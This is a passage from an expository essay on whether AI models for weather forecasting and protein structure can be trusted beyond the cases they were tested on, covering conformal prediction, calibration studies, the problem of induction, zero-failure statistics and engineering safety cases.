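where $w(x)$ is the weight of the new case. The new case also has a share. Its error is still unknown, so the method counts that error as infinite. The interval extends to the smallest error at which the accumulated shares reach 90%.

Suppose a forecaster has 40 calibration days, 32 mild and 8 hot. The errors on mild days are all below 2 degrees, and those on hot days are 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7 and 4.5. Without weights, $k$ is 37 and the interval is ±3.0 degrees. If half the days next summer are hot, that interval will cover nearly all mild days but only about five in eight hot ones, which is roughly 81% of all days.

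Hot days will be 2.5 times as common as in the calibration data and mild days 0.625 times as common, so each hot day should count four times as much as a mild one. If each mild day has a weight of 1 and each hot day a weight of 4, the calibration weights add up to 64, and a new hot day brings the total to 68. To reach 90% of that, or 61.2, the interval has to include all eight hot days, which makes it ±4.5 degrees.

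Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on NASA measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. With a target of 90%, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of test cases drawn from the same mix as the calibration data. When they changed the mix of test cases, coverage fell to 82.2%. Reweighting raised it to 90.8%, though they used the exact weights, which a real user would have to estimate.

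This repair doesn't help with a record day. If the calibration data come from a range in which such days never occur, calculating the weight means dividing by zero. The new case then has all of the weight, and the interval runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, which is correct but amounts to making no forecast. The interval can also be infinite for days that are only rare. If the calibration days have a total weight of 64 and a new day has a weight of 8, the calibration days hold 64/72, or 89%, of the total. According to *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026), the interval is infinite whenever that share is below the target.

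### Confidence estimates beyond the data

The usual alternatives to an infinite interval do badly. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 ways of producing 95% intervals on seven engineering problems. These included predicting the strength of concrete older than 28 days from tests on younger concrete, and predicting a power plant's output in the hottest quarter of hours from data on the remaining hours.

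The conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every problem when new cases came from the same range as the training data. Outside that range, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a finite interval. Choosing the settings that worked best within the range didn't help, because improvements there had almost no correlation with improvements outside it. Gaussian processes, whose intervals widen with distance from the training data, sometimes reached full coverage, but only with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of outcomes.

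The twelfth method, the reweighted one, gave an infinite interval for 98% of cases on the five problems where every new case lay outside the training range. For the few concrete samples that received a finite interval, the interval contained the true value only 67% of the time.

This method estimates the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish calibration inputs from new ones, so the classifier can also detect unfamiliar inputs. It correctly flagged older concrete and faster ships as unfamiliar. But Lawal and colleagues also tested an air-quality sensor that was calibrated before December and then used through the winter. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, yet the cold and the sensor's ageing had changed what a given reading meant. The classifier can't detect such a change, and the method kept giving finite intervals even though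 its guarantee no longer applied.

Detecting unfamiliar cases is hard for proteins and weather too. The similarity measure in Runs N' Poses requires the ligand's measured pose, so nobody can calculate it before the experiment. In weather prediction, conditions a few days before a record heatwave may look ordinary.

### Error bars on AI weather forecasts

AI weather ensembles are often close to calibrated in ordinary weather. Forecasters check this by dividing an ensemble's spread by the typical error of its average, which should give about 1. For the AI system in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), this ratio averaged between 0.92 and 0.97 over the first ten days, depending on the variable. *U-Cast* (2026) reports that its model's ensembles tend to be too narrow, particularly for pressure and surface wind, and that ArchesWeatherGen's and GenCast's are better calibrated.

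A stricter test is whether a stated range contains the outcome as often as it should. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to GenCast, ECMWF's AIFS ensemble, and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with AI. The ranges were mostly too narrow. Coverage was even worse for extremes, defined as days when the actual value was in the top 5% for that place and date.

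The forecaster's dilemma again explains some of that drop, because the study picked those days by their outcome. In the earlier example of a temperature with equal predictable and unpredictable parts, a perfect forecaster's 90% range would contain the outcome on only 31% of the days that turned out 4 degrees above normal. Low coverage on extremes therefore doesn't by itself show that the AI ensembles are badly calibrated.

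Asch and colleagues then corrected the ranges with a form of conformal prediction that continually adjusts them. In its simplest version, each miss widens the next range at both ends, for example by 0.45 degrees, and each success narrows it by 0.05. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the range settles at a width that misses about 10% of the time. Overall coverage came within one percentage point of the target within days. This method doesn't need new days to resemble old ones, because it responds to whatever errors occur. But it widens the range only after a miss and guarantees coverage only as a long-run average, so it may still miss on the first day of an unprecedented heatwave. Coverage of extreme temperatures improved without reaching the target, and coverage of extreme rain hardly improved.

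A model that produces a single forecast gives no spread, so researchers sometimes create one by running it from many slightly different starting states. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, ran GraphCast, FuXi and SFNO from 50 starting states per forecast. The ensembles were still less skilful than the IFS and AIFS ensembles. How the researchers varied the starting states mattered less than which model they used. That makes sense, because all 50 members come from one network, so their spread reflects uncertainty about the starting state but not the network's own errors. If the network underestimates extremes, all 50 members may be too low.

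WeatherNext 2's probabilities for the 2022 heat records were nearly right, which is better evidence that AI ensembles can be trusted on record-breaking weather. But researchers learned this by comparing the probabilities with what happened, so the result is itself a score for record heat of that size. It doesn't show that a model's own confidence can replace a score.

### Two confidence scores for one protein

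Confidence scores for proteins with new folds can disagree completely. Sahakyan, Babajanyan and colleagues (2025), in *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences*, simulated how the first protein folds might have evolved. Their program started with random chains of 24 amino acids, mutated them, predicted each structure with ESMFold, and favoured chains whose predicted structures had high confidence and many internal contacts. They ran it 200 times, and more than half of the resulting proteins had no close match among natural structures.

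One of these, from simulation 2, had a new fold. After a further round of selection, ESMFold gave it a mean pLDDT of 91.1, while AlphaFold 3 gave the same sequence 41.6. When the researchers supplied an alignment of related sequences from the simulation, the mean pLDDT rose to 95.9. The text describes this as an improvement in AlphaFold 3, but the methods and a figure caption indicate that the run used ColabFold, which is based on AlphaFold 2. A protein from simulation 19 showed the same pattern, scoring 94.3 with ESMFold, 36.7 with AlphaFold 3, and 95.5 with the simulated alignment.

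ESMFold's high scores for these sequences may reflect overconfidence, because the program selected the sequences for those scores. If ESMFold is overconfident about some unusual sequences, thousands of rounds of selection are likely to find them. The simulated alignment doesn't provide independent support either. Its sequences survived because they also scored highly, so any pairs of residues that change together in it reflect ESMFold's predictions of which residues touch. AlphaFold 3 may have recovered those predictions from the alignment, rather than gained information it had lacked about the true structure.

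Physics-based simulations are a more independent check. Sahakyan and colleagues simulated the motion of every atom in all 200 proteins, and 163 kept their shape in three separate runs. Because the simulations started from the predicted structures, they show that a shape doesn't quickly fall apart, but not that the chain would fold into it. The study included no laboratory experiments, so nobody knows whether 91.1 or 41.6 was the better estimate.

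### Human proteins that laboratories later solved

Some human proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicted with low confidence have measured structures. Zheng, Wuyun and colleagues built DMFold, which gives AlphaFold 2 larger and more varied alignments from databases with 40 billion sequences (*Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2*, 2024). They ran it on 5,042 human proteins whose models in the AlphaFold database had a mean pLDDT below 70. For 1,934 of these proteins, DMFold's models had a mean pLDDT of 70 or more.

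For 48 of the 5,042 proteins, laboratories had published structures too recent to be in AlphaFold 2's training data. Among DMFold's models of these proteins, 85% of those with a confidence score (pLDDT) above 70 had the right fold, meaning a TM-score above 0.5. The figure for models below that cutoff was 76%, only nine percentage points lower.

pLDDT is probably more useful than this comparison suggests. All 48 proteins have structures that a laboratory could measure, which leaves out the disordered proteins that low pLDDT often flags correctly. A TM-score of 0.5 is also a lenient test, and a model can pass it with large local errors that pLDDT would detect. Still, it would be a mistake to discard every low-confidence model as wrong.

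AlphaFold 2's low confidence was a correct warning for one CASP target, T1043-D1. The model found only two related sequences and predicted the wrong fold, with a TM-score of 0.20 and a mean pLDDT of 40. DMFold found 42 related sequences and reached a TM-score of 0.73 with a pLDDT of 71. In this case, pLDDT reflected missing evolutionary information, one of the most common ways for a protein to be unfamiliar.

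### Agreement between repeated predictions

Co-folding models can produce many predictions for the same protein and ligand, and close agreement among them might be a better sign of accuracy than the confidence score. Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, using seven models on Runs N' Poses with 25 predictions per model for each case.

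The models' own confidence was of little use for choosing among the 25 poses. In about three quarters of cases, the poses were all correct or all wrong, so the choice made no difference. In the rest, picking the pose with the highest ipTM (a confidence score for the contact between protein and ligand) succeeded 60.4% of the time, compared with 58.6% for picking at random.

The researchers measured agreement with the CORE Score, which uses the distances from each pose to the three poses most similar to it. A distance of $d$ ångströms counts as a penalty of $d/2$, capped at 1, and the score is 1 minus the average penalty over all the poses.

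A pose whose nearest neighbours are 0.4, 0.6 and 3 Å away gets penalties of 0.2, 0.3 and 1, or 0.5 on average. If all 25 poses are identical, the score is 1.

The CORE Score separated right from wrong predictions with an average area under the curve of 0.866, compared with 0.757 for ipTM. Among top-ranked predictions, 96.1% were right in the tenth of cases with the most agreement and 5.8% in the tenth with the least. The corresponding figures for ipTM were 92.1% and 27.3%, so agreement is especially good at identifying failures.

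Agreement was also a useful signal in less familiar cases. When agreement was in the top quarter but similarity to the training data was in the bottom quarter, 82.4% of 205 predictions were right. In the opposite case, where complexes were familiar but agreement was low, 30.7% of 212 predictions were right. For one complex with 4.6% similarity, every model placed all 25 poses correctly. For another with 90.2% similarity, four of six models produced no correct poses.

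More than one in six of those 205 predictions were wrong despite the close agreement. Broster and colleagues point out that a model can repeatedly produce the same wrong answer, and that the CORE Score's usefulness depends on how current models behave when sampled repeatedly. Developers could change that behaviour without making the models more accurate, so each new model would need its own check against measured structures.

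### Whether different models make the same mistakes

The CORE Score compares predictions from one model. Agreement between different models seems more convincing, but its strength as evidence depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose two models each place 30% of unfamiliar ligands correctly, and two wrong poses match by chance one time in 20. If the errors are independent, both models are right 9% of the time and agree on a wrong pose about 2.5% of the time, so they are right in 79% of the cases where they agree.

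Now suppose that in 30% of cases both models copy the same misleading structure from their training data, and that otherwise their errors are independent. Each model is still right 30% of the time overall. But when they agree, they are right only 29% of the time, so their agreement is not useful evidence that they are right.

Earlier examples suggest that shared errors of this kind occur. AlphaFold 2 and 3 both wrongly predicted that the human protein BCCIP alpha has the same fold as its close relative. Four co-folding models, all trained on the original CDK2 structure, still placed ATP in the protein's pocket after researchers had replaced every residue that touches it. A biologist who took either agreement as confirmation would have been misled, though nobody has measured how often such errors occur across many proteins.

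The same problem weakens another check on the evolved proteins. Sahakyan and colleagues used the design program ProteinMPNN to generate new sequences for all 200 shapes. AlphaFold 3 gave 182 of these sequences a mean pLDDT above 80, and 177 of those predictions had the intended fold. The researchers describe ESMFold, AlphaFold 3 and ProteinMPNN as three independent models, but all three were trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank. The check also tested the redesigned sequences rather than the evolved ones, so it is evidence only that some sequence could fold into each shape. Agreement with a method that wasn't trained on those structures, such as physics-based docking for a ligand, would be more informative, but Broster and colleagues didn't test this.

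## Whether reliance beyond the scored regime needs an unscored claim

Researchers can check a model's confidence estimates only where they have measurements, so those estimates can't by themselves justify relying on the model beyond the scored regime. A biologist who trusts AlphaFold's predicted structure for a protein unlike any measured one also has to believe that its errors on such proteins will be much like its errors on measured ones. This is a transfer assumption, the claim that a system's errors outside the scored regime will resemble those inside it.

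The argument that nobody can avoid such a claim has four premises:

1. A score is direct evidence only about cases like those scored.
2. People use some systems for cases unlike those scored.
3. Relying on a system in such cases requires the transfer assumption.
4. Scores from inside the scored regime can't establish the transfer assumption on their own.

If all four hold, relying on a system beyond the scored regime depends partly on a claim that has not been tested by scoring. This conclusion is about evidence, so it could be true even of a system that happened to be accurate everywhere.

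Knüsel, Baumberger and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Predictive Uncertainty of Data-Driven Environmental Models*, analyzed a real case similarly. Three models trained on more than 30,000 samples from different continents project how climate change will affect soil levels of selenium, an essential nutrient. The models predicted past selenium levels accurately, but that makes them fit for predicting the far future only if the relationships in the models stay roughly constant. Knüsel and colleagues list this constancy as a separate premise that needs its own justification.

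### What makes two cases alike

The word "like" may seem too vague for the first premise to mean much. Every new protein resembles the scored ones in some ways and differs in others, and the argument has no criterion for which differences matter.

*A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton, 2003) argues that facts about the subject, rather than any universal rule, license each inductive inference (an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones). For example, if some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can securely infer that all samples of bismuth do. If some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, the inference that all samples of wax do has the same form but is weak. The inferences differ in strength because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

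On this view, which cases are alike has to be worked out separately for proteins and for weather. Benchmarking usually omits this step. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (Schmidt, Benson and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarking treats data as exchangeable, although a climate model's performance can depend strongly on the site and season.

Scores can help identify which differences matter. For ligands, the Mac1 and Runs N' Poses results suggest that similarity of pocket and pose is a better guide to AlphaFold 3's accuracy than chemical similarity. But this method works only for features that vary among the scored cases. All the weather forecasts scored so far come from the climate of recent decades, so comparing them reveals little about errors in a much warmer climate.

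*On judging the credibility of climate predictions* (Otto, Ferro and colleagues, 2015) offers a practical definition, under which two predictions belong to the same reference class if there is no reason to believe in advance that one will turn out better than the other. This makes the first premise close to true by definition. It also makes likeness depend on what the user knows, since somebody who knows nothing about proteins has no reason to expect AlphaFold to do better on one than on another. Any definition will have borderline cases, but some cases are clear. A protein with thousands of known relatives and a stable fold is like the proteins in CASP, while a disordered protein with no relatives isn't.

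### Cases that scoring hasn't reached yet

The scored regime keeps growing, so the second premise may be less obvious than it seems. A few years ago nobody had scored AI weather models on record-breaking weather, and now several groups have. Perhaps every use will eventually fall inside the scored regime.

A score may come too late for the user. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, gives the example of a model that simulates how radioactive material would spread from a damaged nuclear reactor. Its users don't want to wait for an accident to learn whether it works. Some predictions will never be scored. Climate models project warming under several scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions, and at most one of those scenarios will happen.

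Parker defends judging a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, not by how accurate it is in general. A model is adequate in a type of use if people who use it that way will very likely achieve their purpose. The type of use includes the user, the method and the circumstances. In Parker's example of a model that predicts storm surges for the US National Hurricane Center, the circumstances include "a climate like today's".

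A direct test of a model's adequacy uses a sample of the type of use in question, while an indirect test uses the model's performance in some other use. By this definition, thirty years of good surge forecasts are a direct test for next year but an indirect one for a much warmer coast, even though the users, computers and coastline are the same. Parker notes that it can be quite hard to determine how much can be inferred about one context from success in another.

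Long-term climate projections are a clear example. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), nobody can directly test how well a measure of past accuracy predicts the quality of a projection, because no observed period had changes exactly analogous to those expected this century. Climate change also moves ordinary weather forecasting towards the edge of the conditions it has been scored on. Navarro, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Machine Learning Climate Models Work in Changing Climate Dynamics?* that climate change is making unprecedented events more frequent and more severe.

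Some careful users apparently avoid using a system beyond the cases it has been scored on. Schmidt and colleagues found that only two of the 60 papers that had cited ACE2, an AI climate emulator, by June 2026 had used it in a practical application to produce new knowledge. Caution about unfamiliar methods is one likely reason, though Schmidt and colleagues also blame poor accessibility and a lack of specialised knowledge. Structural biologists are more willing to look up predictions for proteins unlike any that a laboratory has measured.

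### Doing without the transfer assumption

Some users don't need the system to be right, because they check its output before relying on it. Mathematicians accept an AI-written Lean proof because Lean's kernel has checked it. A crystallographer can use a predicted structure as a first guess when interpreting X-ray data, and the data will usually expose a bad guess. In both cases people rely on the check, so the third premise can cover only outputs that people act on unchecked.

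Other users need only a much weaker claim. Suppose a laboratory can test 300 designed proteins and needs only one that binds. If just 1% of such designs work, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 95%. The laboratory therefore only has to assume that the hit rate won't fall to almost zero, not that it will match the rate from earlier targets. A city deciding whether to evacuate needs a far stronger claim, because it has one forecast and one decision.

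Otto and colleagues propose a way to use scores from cases that differ from the new one. The scores set an upper limit on how well the model can be expected to do if the new problem is harder than the scored ones, and a lower limit if it is easier. For example, if 90% of a model's errors on ordinary days are below 2 degrees, someone who judges record heat to be harder to predict should expect at most 90% of errors to be below 2 degrees on record days. This upper limit guards against overconfidence but gives no reason to rely on the model. To justify reliance, the user would need scores from a class of problems harder than the case at hand.

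Judgments about which predictions are harder can also be wrong. Otto and colleagues tested such judgments on HadCM3, a British climate model, using predictions of global temperature started every year from 1960 to 2000. They correctly expected larger errors ten years ahead than one year ahead. They also expected HadCM3 to predict the output of a French climate model better than it predicted the real world, since climate models have more in common with each other than with the real climate, but its errors were smaller for the real world. This mistake would have made a user too cautious, which is safer than being too confident, but a similar mistake could go the other way. Otto and colleagues suggest practising such judgments on existing experiments. They add that practice helps most if the same things mislead people in the practice cases and in the real problem, which is a transfer assumption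 about the people making the judgments.

A model can also be relied on for something less demanding. The philosopher Joel Katzav proposed assessing climate models by whether their results are real possibilities, meaning roughly outcomes that there is no good reason to rule out. Parker treats identifying such possibilities as an easier purpose, for which the same model might be adequate. The thousands of AI hindcasts of summer 2023 could identify heatwaves worth preparing for, even if they are a poor guide to how likely those heatwaves were. But a model can produce impossible results too, as AlphaFold 2 does when it predicts loops with bond angles that no protein could have, so somebody still has to judge that an unprecedented heatwave in the hindcasts is physically possible.

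The third premise is therefore too strict as stated. Anyone who relies on an unchecked output needs some claim about how large its errors could be, but the claim that they will be about the same as before is only the simplest such claim.

### Two models with the same scores

Two versions of FourCastNet, one trained with strong tropical cyclones and one without, provide the clearest support for the fourth premise. They scored about equally on ordinary weather and weak cyclones, but only the version trained with strong cyclones could forecast a Category 5 storm with any success. A forecaster given one of the models without a label could not have told which it was from any number of those scores.

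Nelson Goodman posed an abstract version of this problem. As Norton recounts it, a green emerald confirms that all emeralds are green, but it equally confirms that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if examined before some future time and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits both claims, but the claims imply different colors for emeralds examined after that time.

Hypotheses about weather models can be compared in the same way. One hypothesis is that a model is accurate at all temperatures. Another is that it is accurate up to the old record and increasingly too cool above it. Every score from days below the record fits both. Most people feel entitled to ignore Goodman's word "grue" because it is so contrived, and the philosopher W. V. Quine defended this by saying that green is a natural kind and grue isn't. That defence is much weaker for neural networks, because Zhang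 and colleagues suspected that three real models had this kind of soft cap on temperature.

The best objection to the fourth premise is that some systems have been applied to new cases for years. Each round of CASP includes proteins that no entrant has seen. If predictions keep succeeding on them, the scores seem to test the transfer assumption itself.

Success on novel cases supports relying on a model for some other novel cases. AlphaFold 2's accuracy on the 215 crystal structures that probably had no similar known structure is direct evidence of how accurate it will be on other such proteins. A biologist with another such protein is inside the scored regime, however new its fold. But success with one kind of novelty is little evidence of success with another. AlphaFold's results on new folds did not indicate that it would usually miss the second fold of a protein that has two, or that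 AlphaFold 3 would misplace most ligands in unfamiliar poses. Inferring accuracy on new poses from accuracy on new folds requires assuming that the two kinds of novelty are alike in the ways that matter, and scores on new folds can't establish that.

A sceptic might reply that the fourth premise proves too much. Nobody has scored tomorrow's forecast either, so by this reasoning even an ordinary weather forecast rests on an unscored claim. This is the problem of induction, usually credited to David Hume. We cannot prove deductively that the future will resemble the past, because the conclusion of an induction could always be false. An inductive argument for it would either be circular or need another induction to support it, and so on.

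The sceptic is strictly right about tomorrow, but Hume's doubt applies equally to ordinary days and to records, so it gives no reason to treat them the same in practice. Forecasters have assumed that tomorrow's errors will be like last year's, and for ordinary days they have been able to check this thousands of times. When Zhang and colleagues checked the corresponding assumption for single AI forecasts of record heat, it failed, though some of that failure may have been due to the scoring. Someone who accepts induction for ordinary days therefore still needs a further reason to extend it to records.

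Norton's answer to Hume is that facts license inductions, and other inductions support those facts. Tracing this support back is ordinary scientific work, and Norton argues that it leads to no infinite or demonstrably harmful regress, though how the chains of support end remains an open question. According to Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, the regress is supposed to stop because facts, unlike beliefs, don't need justifying. That may explain what makes an inference good, but a forecaster also has to find out whether the fact is true.

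### What a run of successes can show

Even for cases exactly like those scored, a short record supports only a weak claim. Suppose a model has forecast 28 independent cases of extreme heat without a serious miss. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{28}$. The highest failure rate that would still produce it one time in 20 is given by

$$(1-p)^{28}=0.05, \qquad p=1-0.05^{1/28}\approx 0.101$$

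So a model that fails in 10% of cases could quite easily have a perfect record.

The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. With no failures in $n$ cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. They give it for samples of more than 30 cases. With 28 cases, its estimate of 10.7% is slightly high. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

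Van Velthoven and colleagues' 28 cases of heat far beyond the old record were individual grid cells at particular times, so several may have belonged to the same heatwave. If they came from only five independent heatwaves, success in all five would be compatible with a failure rate of 45%.

Engineers met this difficulty long before AI weather models. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testing could show about such a requirement. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for a time $t_0$ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time $t$ is then

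$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is one half. For even odds of a billion hours without a failure, an observer would first have to watch it run without one for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini give a similar formula for separate trials. After $n$ successes in $n$ trials, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. For the 28 heat cases that is 29/30, which leaves about a 3.3% chance of failure in the next case. The chance that the next 28 all succeed is only 51%. Littlewood and Strigini themselves apply the formula to methods of developing software. If a method has produced four reliable products out of four, the expected chance that the fifth will be reliable is 5/6. An argument that a system will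 cope with a new kind of case because it has coped with other kinds likewise has very few trials to count and no assurance that they are comparable.

The starting opinion matters a good deal when there are no failures to count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting advice. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice, puts the chance of failure in the next heat case at 1.7%, about half the other estimate of 3.3%. The paper also warns that cautious upper limits can cause errors in later calculations. A planner who used the 10% limit as the expected failure rate would predict about three times as many missed heatwaves as one who used the 3.3% estimate.

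Very high confidence therefore has to come from somewhere other than the tests. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The observer would essentially have to believe this before testing began. Littlewood and Strigini accept that strong prior beliefs can be justified, for instance when engineers make a small change to a simple and well-understood design, but they find little evidence to justify them for complex software. British guidelines for nuclear power at the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. By the rule of three, demonstrating even that probability would take about 30,000 representative tests without a failure.

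All these figures depend on the tests resembling real use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that testing a program in one environment could not predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment places on software. Weather forecasters have an obvious measure of stress, the margin by which a temperature exceeds the old record. For the AI models that Zhang and colleagues tested, errors on heat records grew almost in proportion to that margin. Extending the trend to a larger margin is more sensible than assuming the errors will stay the same, but it is still a claim about heat on which nobody has scored the models.

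### Support that doesn't come from scores

A claim can be unscored and still have good support. In weather prediction, for example, the equations of fluid motion have long been tested outside meteorology, so part of the claim that a physics-based model will cope with record heat has, in effect, been scored elsewhere.

The rest of the claim concerns the model's approximate formulas for processes such as cloud formation. Developers fit these formulas to past observations, and unprecedented weather may fall outside the conditions they were fitted to, even though the model's other equations are correct. Physics-based models do miss record-breaking weather, as the IFS ensemble did in 2022.

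An AI model trained on the atmosphere also may not have learned the physical laws that govern it. According to Knüsel and colleagues, a model's accurate fit to past data is inconclusive evidence that it represents the most important mechanisms. FourCastNet, for example, scored well on ordinary weather but did not reproduce the balance between pressure and wind near the centres of cyclones. Hybrid models such as NeuralGCM partly address this problem by building in some of the physical laws.

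Norton recommends placing the risk of an induction in a specific fact rather than a general rule, because people can investigate a fact. A forecaster who reasons that the model will be right again because it has been right before has no such fact to investigate. GraphCast's success with the Dubai rain of April 2024 suggests a better claim, that the model can forecast a storm unprecedented for one place if its training data contain equally heavy storms of the same type elsewhere. Sun and colleagues attribute the Dubai success to such storms, and a forecaster can check whether the data contain them. The claim does not support relying on GraphCast for a storm heavier than any in its training data.

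In *Building confidence in climate model projections*, Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017) considered three kinds of support for climate models: agreement with observations, agreement with other models, and background knowledge. They concluded that all three together don't guarantee that a model is adequate for long-term projections, but that each gives a reason to think it is, which further information can strengthen. AI models can have the same kinds of support, though often less of it. Agreement between networks counts for less if they share training data, and background knowledge is harder to apply to a network whose internal workings nobody can interpret. Knüsel and colleagues call the result second-order uncertainty, meaning that users are unsure about the predictions and also about how unsure to be.

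In 1973, the meteorologist John Sawyer predicted that the world would warm by 0.6 °C between 1969 and 2000. Nobody could check the prediction at the time, but it had good physical support, including an estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. According to Skeptical Science's *How well have climate models projected global warming?*, the observed warming was between 0.51 and 0.56 °C. Sawyer overestimated future carbon dioxide levels and assumed a weaker response to them than today's best estimate, so the two errors may have partly cancelled out. The prediction was close, but the same method might have done worse over a period in which the errors didn't offset each other.

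## How a safety case can state and limit claims beyond the scored regime

People who rely on a system beyond its scored regime can at least write down their assumptions and decide in advance what to do if one proves wrong. Engineers in dangerous industries do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks for advanced AI.

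### The parts of a safety case

For a car with a camera system that detects pedestrians, the main claim might be that the system detects them reliably enough for the car to brake in time. The evidence might be its results on 10,000 test photographs. The argument explains why those results support the claim, for example because the photographs resemble the streets where the car will drive. An assumption is something the argument relies on without showing it to be true, such as that the car will use the system only in daylight.

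If all the photographs show daylight scenes, anyone who uses the car at night relies on the transfer assumption, expecting its errors at night to be like those in daylight. A good safety case lists this as an assumption, or makes it a separate claim with its own evidence, such as tests at night, rather than leaving it unstated in the step from the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. An argument would have had to explain why the test results also hold for attackers and methods that weren't in the tests.

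### Deciding which cases are outside

Chemical regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. They use models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure. In *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), OECD member countries agreed on five principles for judging such models. One is that a model should have a defined applicability domain, the range of chemicals for which its developers claim reliable predictions. Under the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), developers may choose how to define this domain, and regulators should check each new substance against the definition.

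Suppose developers built a model for alcohols and ketones with molecular weights between 50 and 300. A phosphorus-based pesticide with a molecular weight of 250 is within the weight range but belongs to neither chemical class, so it is outside the model's domain. The regulator should then disregard the prediction unless there is a good reason to use it, for example if the regulator needs a number and no experiment is possible. For a substance near the edge of the domain, the regulator has to look at other signs of reliability, such as how well the model does on similar substances.

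The framework also describes an easily overlooked failure in models that search a molecule for fragments known to cause harm and predict no effect if they find none. When a molecule contains an unfamiliar fragment, "no effect" may only mean that the model has no information about that fragment. Developers can usually improve a model's measured performance by narrowing its domain, so a score means little unless the domain is reported with it.

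A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its manufacturer designed it to drive itself. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the EU amended in March 2026, the manufacturer sets these conditions, including rain, fog, light, lane markings and geographical area. While moving, the car must detect when a condition no longer holds, and it must come to a safe stop at the boundary. It must also anticipate the boundary, since stopping takes time. At the regulation's normal braking limit of 4 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop.

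The list of conditions may be incomplete. For example, low, bright sunlight can impair a car's cameras. If the manufacturer listed rain, fog and darkness but forgot glare, the car could leave the conditions it was safe in without detecting that it had. As Hawkins notes in *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, published lists of conditions help manufacturers avoid known omissions but cannot guarantee completeness.

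The United Nations' first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, adopted on 24 June 2026, take a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). They also require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform on the road (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Testing before release can't replace this monitoring. The EU regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible safety target, and by the rule of three, demonstrating that would take about 30 million hours without a death.

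A method called AMLAS applies similar ideas to a single machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it, and each stage produces part of the safety argument. Developers have to record their key assumptions, and the finished system has to monitor whether they still hold. In one example, a car may use its pedestrian detector only in daylight, so it measures the light and hands control back to a human driver when it gets too dark.

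Under AMLAS, the rest of the system should also cope with the component's errors. In another example, a detector is right 80% of the time, so the car uses the majority result from several video frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in dark clothing in one frame may miss the same person in all five. The real improvement could be much smaller, and developers would have to measure it.

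These methods work best when someone can check whether a case falls inside the boundary before relying on the output. For example, a car can measure light, and a regulator can look up a chemical's class. A biologist can count the related sequences in an alignment, so an applicability domain for AlphaFold 2 could require at least 30 of them. But detecting unfamiliar inputs automatically is often unreliable, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance which days will break a record.

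### A heat-warning service

Suppose a city has never recorded a temperature above 38 °C. Its warning service looks three days ahead and issues an ordinary warning when 34 °C is likely. When the chance of reaching 39 °C is at least 10%, it issues an emergency alert, which opens cooling centres and sends staff to check on people who live alone. The 10% threshold makes sense if missing an emergency is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The service uses Google DeepMind's AI ensemble WeatherNext 2, with the physics-based IFS ensemble as a fallback.

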